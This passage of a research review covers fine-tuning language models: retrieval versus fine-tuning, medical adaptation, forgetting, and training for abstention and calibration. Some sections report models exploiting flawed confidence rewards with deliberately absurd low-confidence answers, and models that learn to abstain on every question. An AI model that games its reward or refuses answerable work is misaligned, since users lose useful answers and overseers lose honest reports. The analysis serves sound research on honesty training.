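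The best explanation for the clash with the medical result is what the collections contained. GPT-4 had written the event questions from the same passages that the search program later searched, so there was always an answer to find. Nothing guaranteed this for MedQA. The 2023 results themselves support this explanation, since the same models and search method gained far more on the events than on MMLU. (The events were also new to the models, which left more room for improvement.)

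The type of question probably matters too. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) notes that several strong results for retrieval come from questions that require only one fact or very little combining of facts. A licensing-exam question, by contrast, may describe a patient's age, history and test results, then ask for the next step in treatment.

Model size is a weaker explanation, because the older study's models were only somewhat larger (7B against 4B) and were also more than a year older. The two studies also used different kinds of fine-tuning, a few passes over some Wikipedia articles in one and a full medical adaptation in the other. Their results are therefore compatible. A team choosing between the methods would learn more by checking whether its documents answer its users' questions than by relying on either study's average.

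### Medical models that barely beat their base models

MedGemma's gain looks unusual compared with those of earlier medical models. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they were built from. They chose the best prompt for each model and counted a win or a loss only when the difference was statistically significant. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.4% of the comparisons on medical knowledge, tied 49.4% and lost 38.2%. On questions about clinical notes, they won 26.7% and lost 56.7%.

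Some of those losses evidently occurred because certain medical models had become worse at giving an answer in the required form, not because they had worse medical knowledge. When Jeong and colleagues forced the models to choose one of the answer letters, the loss rate on medical knowledge fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, though the win rate stayed at about 11%.

Two medical models based on Llama 2 70B won 75% and 87.5% of their comparisons on clinical notes, and lost none, when prompted without worked examples. But they may have improved largely by learning how to answer a question, since Llama 2 70B had no training in following instructions and the medical training data for both models included conversations.

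Medical training gave models a slightly better starting point for further training. After Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on each test's training questions, the medical versions were 1.6% more accurate on average on medical knowledge, but had no consistent advantage on clinical notes. One likely reason for the small gains is that developers already train general models on a lot of medical text, perhaps including the same research articles.

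Buskila's experiment partly updates the earlier evidence, using a newer pair of models and finding a clearer benefit from medical training. However, it used the same prompt for both models, and Jeong and colleagues found that a single fixed prompt can exaggerate this benefit. Formatting errors don't explain the result, since MedGemma gave unusable answers less than 0.5% of the time and Gemma never did.

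### Training a model to cope with bad retrieval

Fine-tuning can also make retrieval work better. *Finetune-RAG* (Lee, Lin and Tan, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that each contained a question, a true passage and an invented one. The target answer used only the true passage. After 20 training steps, accuracy on unseen prompts rose from 76.97% to 98.18%, as judged by GPT-4o. The test set had about 165 questions, so wrong answers fell from 38 to 3.

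This is a large improvement, but on a fairly easy version of the problem. Every test prompt contained one true passage, and the invented passages came from the same data set as those used in training, so the model may have learned to recognize their style. An out-of-date clinical guideline is harder to reject because it reads like a current one. The data set mixes legal documents, scientific papers and news, but Lee and colleagues did not hold out any of these from training, so the result doesn't show whether the skill transfers to a new domain.

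Bhushan and colleagues studied a different failure, where the search finds nothing useful and the model has to rely on memory. An earlier method gave the model useful passages for some training questions and only irrelevant ones for the rest. The model tended to memorise the facts for which the passages had been useless and to depend on retrieval for the others. Bhushan and colleagues showed the model the same question both with and without useful passages, along with several versions of the answer. This improved recall of the words in the correct answers by up to 10%, in relative terms, over existing methods.

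This approach trains the model to answer even when the passages it is given do not help. That is appropriate if the model learned the fact during training, but if it did not, the approach risks teaching it to guess.

### What new facts do to old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this risk in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first tested which questions Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer, asking each one many times with different examples in the prompt. If the model never produced the right answer, they labelled the underlying fact unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

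The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer with known ones. As it learned them, it became less accurate on the test questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

Here *K* and *U* are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training. When every training fact was unknown, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% over the same period on the facts that the model had originally known best.

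Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. But stopping early also leaves the model without most of the new facts, so it doesn't suit a team that is fine-tuning to add them.

Both effects also appeared, though more weakly, on types of question that were absent from training. Gekhman and colleagues trained on 12 types, such as where a place is, and held back seven others, such as who founded an organisation. On the seven held-back types, the benefit of known examples was 3.2, or 44% of the 7.3 found on the trained types, and the harm from unknown examples was 3.0, or 36% of 8.3. All the questions were short and concerned facts from Wikidata, so the held-back types differed only modestly from the trained ones.

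Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was probably learning to give answers that its knowledge did not support. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence for a different cause. They first reproduced the effect in newer models. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned 8,000 unknown facts alongside 8,000 known ones, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points from its peak. Then they invented places and taught the model which country each one was in. Some of the places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes.

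With a million invented places, realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, and codes by no more than 4. Partly scrambled names fell in between. With 10,000 places, the loss rose from 2.1 points for codes to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 as the names resembled real ones more closely in the model's activations. If the model were simply learning to answer without knowledge, realistic names and codes should have done similar harm.

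Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each subject has a vector that the network uses to look up its answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for other places, in proportion to how much their vectors overlap with Bergadena's. Milan's vector overlaps with it a lot, so enough such updates can raise the score of "Greece" for Milan above that of "Italy". The total disturbance to an old fact depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their mean squared overlap with it. The model predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but not its size. With the overlaps measured in the experiment, it predicts that a million random codes would cause far more disturbance than 10,000 realistic names, but the codes did less damage.

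This suggests that, within a domain, new facts do the most harm to similar old facts. Teaching a model about new drugs might mostly disturb what it knows about existing drugs with similar names. An average gain on medical questions could therefore hide new errors within medicine. MedGemma missed 144 questions that the general model got right, though there is no evidence that interference was the cause.

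### Limiting the damage

Kaplan and colleagues cut the 15-point loss to about 2 points by self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass on facts it already knew, to teach it the question format, and saved a copy. They then taught it the new facts with an added penalty whenever its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model still learned nearly as many new facts, within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning. A team that wants only to teach a format can instead train just the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. Trained this way, the model learned 1% of the new facts and kept almost all of the old ones.

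Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, changed only the learning rate. Their method, FINCH, rests on a proof that the forgetting caused by one training step has an upper limit:

forgetting ≤ C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch (how badly the model predicts it), and C₁ and C₂ are constants. FINCH keeps η√L roughly constant by making η proportional to 1/√L. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1, so the model takes smaller steps when the text is most unfamiliar. The proof doesn't establish that this is the best schedule, so the case for FINCH depends on experiments.

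In one of these, Qwen3-4B learned facts about 200 fictional authors. The table shows its accuracy on questions about them, then the changes in its results on general tests compared with the original model. TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions, and HaluEval tests whether it can spot a false answer shown beside a correct one. The last column shows the change in Brier score on TruthfulQA. An increase means the model's stated confidence has become less accurate.

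| | New facts | MMLU | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −19.6 | −13.9 | −9.8 | +14.7 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −0.8 | −2.6 | +3.3 | +9.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning gained 30 points on questions about the authors but lost 19.6 on MMLU. Its retained share, the MMLU change divided by that gain, was therefore about −65%. FINCH's retained share was about −3%. A constant low learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the model then scored only 65.8% on the new facts.

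FINCH was much less successful at preserving calibration: the Brier score still rose more than 60% as much as it did under ordinary fine-tuning. A test of accuracy alone would not detect this. Prashant and colleagues tested models of up to 8B parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

### Losing the ability to say "I don't know"

The experiments on new facts mostly counted right answers, so they show little about whether fine-tuning makes a model less likely to abstain. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on either HotpotQA, a set of general questions that require combining facts, or MedMCQA. The researchers then asked it questions that have no good answer, for example because they rest on a false premise or ask about something that doesn't exist. Fine-tuning on HotpotQA made the model much less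 likely to decline such questions.

Two results suggest that the fine-tuned model could still tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When Shi and colleagues trained it on examples of saying "I don't know", most of the lost behaviour returned within 60 training steps. They also trained probes to separate the two kinds of question using the original model's activations. These probes still worked well on the fine-tuned model, so the signal they used had barely changed.

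They then designed a repair that needs only 256 examples, half of them about admitting ignorance and half from the fine-tuning task:

1. Estimate how much each neuron matters for admitting ignorance and for the task, from how strongly the model's loss on each set of examples responds to that neuron's weights.
2. Select neurons that matter for admitting ignorance but much less for the task, in the layers where fine-tuning changed them most. They make up about 20% of the model's parameters.
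3. Return those neurons to their values before fine-tuning.
4. Adjust them slightly so that they work with the neurons that keep their new values.

Shi and colleagues measured the models' F1 on five sets of questions, with a score that rewards declining unanswerable questions and penalises declining answerable ones. After HotpotQA training, the repair raised the average F1 from 52.0 to 72.8, while accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed (30.7% to 30.3%). After MedMCQA training, the average rose from 57.2 to 73.0. Accuracy on MedMCQA stayed at 10.3%, which is too low to show much about how the repair would affect a capable medical model.

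This implies that fine-tuning left the model able to recognise questions it should not answer, but disrupted its ability to act on this. The most persuasive evidence comes from a version of the repair that skips the final adjustment and involves no new training. Returning the selected neurons to their old values raised the average F1 score after HotpotQA training from 52.0 to 66.0. Restoring old weights would be unlikely to bring the behaviour back if the model could no longer recognise which questions to decline.

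The repair may not have found neurons specialised for admitting ignorance. Resetting randomly chosen neurons and then making the final adjustment worked almost as well, averaging 65.4. On the false-premise questions, the repair also narrowed the gap between how often the model declined unanswerable questions and answerable ones, from 23.3 to 17.6 points after HotpotQA training. The F1 score on those questions still rose, so the model probably declined more questions of both kinds.

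Like the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, these are limited because they use questions that have no good answer rather than questions whose answers the model never learned. A model can spot a question about an invented animal from its odd wording, but a question about the dose of a rare drug has no such clue. Shi and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuned models can still recognise when they never learned an answer.

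If it does, a team could fine-tune a model on medicine or law and then restore its tendency to abstain with little extra effort. The repair would still need some labelled examples from each new task to identify which neurons to leave unchanged.

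## Abstention and calibration training tested outside the training domain

Fine-tuning can leave a model less willing to say "I don't know". Abstention training instead teaches a model to decline questions it would get wrong, while calibration training teaches it to attach an accurate confidence to each answer. Both usually need labelled answers from at least one domain. Results in other domains have ranged from almost full transfer to a model that nearly stopped abstaining. Much of this variation seems to come from differences in what each team rewarded.

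### Refusal labels and three-way rewards

The older approach is supervised fine-tuning on refusals. In R-Tuning (2024), developers test a model on the training questions, replace the correct answer with "I don't know" where the model seems unsure, and fine-tune the model on the edited set. The labels go out of date during training because they record what the model could answer before it.

Many newer methods use reinforcement learning with a three-way reward: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a value *r* in between for abstaining. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so the model should answer when *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2. This threshold is 50% when *r* is 0 and 75% when *r* is 0.5. The reward is equivalent to the grading rule of Kalai and colleagues.

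In practice, models respond to *r* in very different ways. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions from MedMCQA. With *r* set to −0.5, −0.25, 0 and 0.3, Granite 3.3 2B abstained on 0%, 7%, 78% and 100% of questions, and Qwen 3 4B on 0%, 6.5%, 16% and 41%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but the difference between the models is large.

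A likely explanation is that Granite could not distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones. A model with this limitation should answer everything when the threshold is below its average accuracy and nothing when the threshold is above it. Granite's accuracy was 47%, and it switched to mostly abstaining when the threshold reached 50%. Qwen's accuracy was 67.5%, above even the highest threshold of 65%, so abstaining on everything was not justified at any threshold.

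At the other extreme, *r* can make almost no difference. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained three models with TruthRL, a 2025 method that uses the three-way reward, at *r* = −0.5, 0 and 0.5. These values imply thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points.

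Part of the problem is the usual training algorithm, GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a hard question, the attempts are often a mix of wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions score above average and are reinforced. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. With *r* = 0 and small training batches, their model soon abstained on every question. All its attempts then scored the same, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce.

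Training can also fail in the opposite direction. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and the trained model never abstained.

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with search agents, which are models that look things up over several steps before answering. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a small fixed amount for refusing. When refusing earned just 0.05, an agent trained from scratch refused 99.9% of questions. They had more success when they varied the reward by question, giving a high reward for refusing only where an earlier version of the agent had usually failed. Per hundred questions, the best of these agents gave about 2 fewer right answers and 16 fewer wrong ones than an agent that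 earned nothing for refusing. The training and test questions came from the same three collections, so this is not evidence of transfer.

### Rewarding stated confidence

A model can also report how likely its answer is to be right, and leave the decision about whether to rely on it to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method they call RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. After each answer, the model writes a short analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the squared gap between *q* and that outcome:

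- right answer: 1 − (1 − *q*)²
- wrong answer: −*q*²

Damani and colleagues proved two things about this reward. For any given answer, the model earns most by stating its true chance of being right, and among answers with accurate confidence, it earns most from the one most likely to be right. Both follow from the average reward. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, that average is

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

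The second term disappears when *q* equals *p*, and the remaining *p*² grows with *p*. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average at a stated confidence of 80%, 0.60 at 100%, and 0.55 at 50%.

The point for a correct answer is essential when the model chooses its own answers. Without it, the model could get a perfect calibration score of 0 by giving a deliberately absurd answer with a confidence of 0, while the honest answer with 80% confidence would earn −0.16.

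Log loss, another common way to score probabilities, brings this problem back even with the correctness point included. It adds ln *q* to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) to the reward for a wrong one. At *q* = *p*, the average reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is −0.19 at *p* = 0.5. An absurd answer with almost no confidence still earns about 0, so the model does better by giving one whenever its best real answer has less than roughly a 65% chance of being right. Log loss has no upper limit, and a fixed bonus for correctness cannot outweigh it on every question. Giving log loss a smaller weight narrows the range of questions where sabotage pays, but never closes it.

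Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that the squared gap is safe only if its weight does not exceed 1. At a weight of 2, for example, an absurd answer scores higher than an honest one whenever *p* is below 0.5. They also found that models trained on real question sets sometimes learned to exploit rewards with this flaw.

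Tan and colleagues also connected confidence rewards with the threshold rule, proving that averaging the rule over many thresholds gives a reward that encourages both accuracy and honest confidence. RLCR's reward is the average that gives threshold *t* a weight of 2(1 − *t*), so it trains a model for every threshold at once, whereas a three-way reward trains it for one.

### How much of RLCR's benefit transferred

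Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each accompanied by paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science and two kinds of mathematics. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, and with a second model trained to judge the first one's answers.

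| | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other six | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate judge | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered ECE by 0.50 on HotpotQA, its training domain, and by 0.19 on the other datasets, so 38% of the improvement carried over. It raised AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on the other datasets, so 93% carried over. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 62.1% on HotpotQA, but only from 53.3% to 56.2% on the other datasets.

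The model therefore remained about as good at ranking its answers, but the level of its confidence was often wrong. These can come apart easily. Suppose a model states 80% for its better answers and 50% for its worse ones, and in training it is right 80% and 50% of the time. In a harder subject it might be right only 50% and 20% of the time. The better answers still have the higher confidence, so the ranking is as useful as before, but every stated figure is 30 points too high. The six test sets differ greatly in difficulty, so a level of confidence learned on HotpotQA was unlikely to suit all of them. (The base model's ECE was also lower on those sets, which left less to remove. RLCR removed 94% of the error on HotpotQA and 48% elsewhere.)

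A team moving to a new subject can correct a model's overall level of confidence with a few labelled answers, using a method such as temperature scaling. A poor ranking of answers by confidence is much harder to repair.

The separate judge transferred less well than RLCR. Its AUROC gain over the base model fell from 0.12 in the training domain to 0.04 on the other sets. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may do better because the model reasons about its uncertainty in writing, because it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improve during training, or because one network both answers and judges. They tested the first explanation by removing the written analysis, which raised RLCR's ECE on the other sets from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding the analysis to the ordinary model lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39, so the reward contributed more to calibration than the reasoning did.

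Damani and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, tested it on five sets of other questions, and did not find the same contrast between ranking and level. About two-thirds of each gain carried over to the other questions (64% for AUROC and 69% for ECE). A version first trained on supervised examples of uncertainty analysis had a better ECE outside mathematics (0.18 instead of 0.25), but its accuracy there was 4 points below the base model's.

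### Sampled answers as a training target

RLCR learns from whether each answer was right. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) instead uses how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. The study measured this variation for Qwen 2.5 7B on two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. It used labelled answers to convert the variation into a probability of error, then rewarded the model for stating an uncertainty close to that probability. The trained model needs only one attempt per question to state its uncertainty.

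On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ECE fell from 22% for the untrained model to 3% for the trained one. Training with the squared gap on the same trivia questions instead raised ECE to 33%, although the two trained versions had almost identical AUROCs of about 0.67. The answers were fixed before the model judged them, so the squared-gap version's lack of a reward for correctness can't explain its higher ECE. More likely, the level of confidence it learned on trivia was badly wrong for school mathematics.

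The next table puts this result beside the two for RLCR. The baseline for the last row is the untrained model with step-by-step reasoning.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC gain, in-domain and out | Retained | ECE reduction, in-domain and out | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (RLCR) | Six other sets | 0.15, 0.14 | 93% | 0.50, 0.19 | 38% |
| Mathematics (RLCR) | Five other sets | 0.11, 0.07 | 64% | 0.29, 0.20 | 69% |
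| General knowledge (answer variation) | GSM8K | 0.154, 0.046 | 30% | 0.270, 0.191 | 71% |

The ranking held up least well in the two tests that moved entirely between mathematics and other questions. This fits the idea that a model judges recalled facts and calculations by partly different signs, but three tests are too few to establish it. The low ECE on GSM8K also calls for some caution, because a model can get a low ECE on a single test set if its average confidence happens to be close to its accuracy there.

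Training a model on how much its answers vary can also reduce the number of labels a team needs. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) combined ten sets of factual questions into a benchmark called HonestyBench, with five sets for training and testing and five for testing only. They first trained a small add-on to the model to predict, before the model answers a question, how consistent its answers will be, using about 560,000 questions and no labels from an answer key. They then trained the add-on on 1,000 questions with labels showing how often the model was right.

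Qwen 2.5 7B was first trained to predict its own consistency on a very large number of questions, then trained with 1,000 labels. This gave an AUROC of 0.84 on both the training sets and the other five. Training with labels for all 560,000 questions gave about 0.86 on both, while using 1,000 labels without the first stage gave 0.73 on the training sets and 0.77 on the others. So 1,000 labels worked nearly as well as 560,000, provided that the model had completed the first stage.

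Transfer was slightly less complete than it appears, because one of the five unfamiliar sets, PopQA, supplied 43% of the test questions and had an AUROC of 0.92, while the other four were between 0.78 and 0.80. If every set counts equally, the average AUROC is 0.84 in-domain and 0.82 out-of-domain. Ni and colleagues also point out that most of the questions in all ten sets come from Wikipedia and have the same open-ended format, so they ran a harder test on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. There the two-stage method beat training on correctness labels alone, even when the label-only training used all 560,000 labels. Learning to predict consistency may carry over to a new format better than learning from correctness labels.

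### Abstaining on biomedical questions after training on general ones

KARL, a method from Gao and colleagues, adjusts the three-way reward to what the model can currently do. The model makes several attempts at each training question. If any attempt is right, the question counts as solvable, and a right answer earns 1 while a wrong answer or an abstention earns −1. If none is right, abstaining earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. To avoid the abstention trap, KARL uses a simpler reward for half of the data in the first stage of training, where right answers earn a reward and wrong answers and abstentions earn 0.

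Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 19,200 general questions from Natural Questions. They tested it on more questions of that kind, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. Each cell shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

| | Natural Questions (trained) | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
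| Before training | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 | 81.7 / 18.0 / 0.3 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 18.4 / 56.8 | 27.9 / 6.5 / 65.6 | 10.3 / 1.9 / 87.8 |
| TruthRL | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 | 71.9 / 10.0 / 18.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 | 80.0 / 10.9 / 9.1 |

KARL raised the score of right minus wrong answers by 42.6 points on Natural Questions and by 36.3 on BioASQ, so it retained 85% of the gain. This is about as close as any of these experiments comes to improving abstention in medicine by training a model on general questions. TruthRL retained 58% of its gain and R-Tuning 41%. KARL's result was weaker on a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, where it retained 55%.

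On ARC-Challenge, KARL gained only 5.4 points, but the model had been wrong on just 18% of the questions, so there was little to gain. R-Tuning lowered the score by 55 points because it made the model abstain on 88% of questions, most of which it could have answered correctly. Wrong answers fell from 18.0% of questions to 1.9%, so a transfer test for abstention would miss this harm unless it also counted the right answers lost.

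### Training that nearly eliminated abstention

*When Silence Is Golden* reports the starkest failure. It trained models on TimeQA, which includes questions with no correct answer, such as who a person was married to in a year after their divorce. It then tested them on SQuAD, whose questions are not about time. The SQuAD test contained 1,531 unanswerable questions along with answerable ones. The table gives results for models trained on the easier half of TimeQA.

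| | Correct refusals (of 1,531) | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, before training | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, supervised | 1,052 | 665 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before training | 193 | 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | 1,062 | 330 |

Reinforcement learning eliminated almost all of the 1.5B model's refusals. Before training, 45% of those refusals were on questions that had an answer, so the loss is smaller than it appears. Still, the trained model answered 1,520 questions that it should have declined. There were signs of the same problem in-domain. Reinforcement learning increased correct refusals on the easy half of TimeQA, but a model trained and tested on the hard half became much more likely to answer questions that had no answer.

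Supervised training had mixed effects. The small model made 214 fewer correct refusals and 382 fewer false ones, while the large model made 869 more correct refusals and 311 more false ones. The two had started at opposite extremes but finished with almost the same number of correct refusals, which may mean that training gave both a similar general tendency to refuse. The benefit was slight on MMLU, where the large model's correct refusals rose from 17 to 42 of roughly 240 and its false refusals rose from 60 to 92. Like TimeQA questions, SQuAD questions were originally written about a passage, which may have made transfer easier.

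Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning for reasoning often weakens this kind of abstention. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark of questions that a model should decline, as showing that models struggle to abstain and often get worse at it after further training in reasoning.

*Abstain-R1* shows that training aimed directly at unanswerable questions can help. It takes most of its test, and the examples for the first stage of training, from parts of AbstentionBench. It then uses reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, some with missing information, such as one that asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. The 3B model earned a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" to such a problem and another 0.7 for identifying what was missing.

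Correct refusals rose from 9.4% to 68.1% on the researchers' own test. On two benchmarks absent from training, they rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and from 82.3% to 91.4%. Each of these gains is about a sixth of the gain on the researchers' own test, although the second benchmark's rate could have risen by at most 18 points. False refusals rose slightly on the first benchmark, from 15.3% to 16.8%. The researchers did not report false refusals for the second, so some of its improvement could come from the model refusing more questions of every kind.

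### Why the results disagree

*When Silence Is Golden* and *Abstain-R1* trained models to decline only unanswerable questions. KARL and RLCR base their rewards on whether the model's answers are correct, so their training also covers questions whose answers the model never learned.

Training a model to decline only unanswerable questions can discourage it from admitting that it doesn't know something. In the TimeQA experiments, abstaining on an answerable question earned nothing, while a wrong answer could earn partial credit for sharing words with the right one. A model that did not know the answer could only gain by guessing. *Abstain-R1* went further and penalized abstaining on an answerable question by 1 point, but did not penalize wrong answers. Without the penalty, false refusals on the researchers' own test rose to 36.2%. But a reward of this form can teach a model to recognize unanswerable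 questions while making it more likely to guess at answerable ones when it doesn't know the answer, such as a question about a drug dose.

The share of unanswerable questions in training also matters, and its effect depends on the reward. In the easy half of TimeQA, 12.4% of the questions had no answer, and the model rarely abstained. When the researchers raised the share to 50%, it abstained on every question. This is unsurprising under their main reward, which gave 1 point for correctly abstaining and up to 2 for a right answer. With half the questions unanswerable, a model that always abstains averages 0.5 points. One that always answers does worse unless it averages more than 1 point on the answerable half, which would be hard for a weak model.

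There is probably no ideal share of unanswerable questions in training data, because a model's initial behavior can evidently matter more than the mix of questions. In the search-agent experiments, a training set with 30% unanswerable questions led to a 52% refusal rate in an agent trained from scratch, but only 2% in one that had first learned from examples of successful searches.

Model size is another plausible cause. The near-total loss of abstention occurred in a 1.5B model, while KARL and RLCR used models of 7B or 8B. However, nobody ran the TimeQA reinforcement learning on a larger model, and Jha and colleagues' two models differed in family as well as size. Training a 1.5B model with KARL or RLCR would help separate the effect of size from that of reward design. If abstention still transferred, the TimeQA reward would look like the main cause.

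### Training the answers and setting the threshold separately

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that developers may not need to train a model to abstain. They could instead train it only to answer correctly and have a separate program withhold any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold.

The comparison with abstention training fixed the share of questions answered, because a model can otherwise look safer just by answering less. At a fixed share, a method can reduce errors only by improving the answers or by choosing better which ones to withhold. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong before training. After training, it abstains on 30 questions, 24 of which it had originally got wrong. Among the 70 it still answers, training corrects 3 more answers than it spoils. That leaves 40 − 24 − 3 = 13 errors in 70 answers, an error rate of 18.6%.

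Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied this accounting to TruthRL, across three models and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions on which TruthRL abstained, the original model had got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% when the original model instead abstained whenever agreement between its sampled answers fell below a threshold, and 59.5% when the threshold was on its ordinary output probabilities. Training with TruthRL therefore gave no better selection of questions to abstain on than thresholding the agreement score. Its remaining advantage came from better answers, with a net gain of about 5 corrections per 100 questions answered.

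They then combined accuracy training with a threshold on a probe's score. At matched answer rates, the combination's error rate was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. The advantage over TruthRL was modest, and the combination did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. A more practical benefit is that a user can change the threshold without retraining the model.

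In the KARL experiments, too, some of what looks like better abstention seems to come from better answering. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama on Natural Questions with a simple reward for correct answers, the model never abstained on BioASQ. Its score there still rose by 20 points, more than half of KARL's gain, because it answered more questions correctly.

Accuracy training can damage the confidence signals that a threshold relies on. In Llama 3.1 8B, it often made the model's own signals, including agreement between samples, much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe held up better, but only after being refitted to the trained model with fresh labels. The tests covered only general-knowledge questions, so they don't establish that the probe or the threshold would work in medicine or law. A team could check the probe and the threshold separately in those fields,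 and a few hundred labelled answers might be enough to reset the threshold without changing the model's weights.

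## Whether training on true or false statements in one subject changes others

One direct test for a single truthful disposition is to change how accurate a model's training answers are in one subject, then test the model in others. If truthfulness is one property, training a model to write accurate biographies should improve its medical answers, and training it on bad medical advice should make its answers about history less accurate. Training for accuracy has transferred to some extent, mostly between kinds of long answer. Training on bad answers has sometimes had much broader effects, but the two sets of experiments differ too much to show that falsehood spreads more easily than accuracy.

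### Rewarding the more accurate answer

Most attempts to train towards accuracy use factuality preference tuning. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, did it as follows:

1. The model writes ten short biographies of the same person.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each biography into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
3. A checking model looks for each claim in the person's Wikipedia article. The biography's score is the share of claims that the article supports. (In a version without Wikipedia, the score depends on how consistently the model answers a question about each claim.)
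4. For every pair of biographies with different scores, the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred answer. Ten biographies give up to 45 pairs.
5. Training makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

where *w* is the preferred answer, *l* is the rejected one, π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. At the start π equals π₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the model comes to favour *w* over *l* more than the original did.

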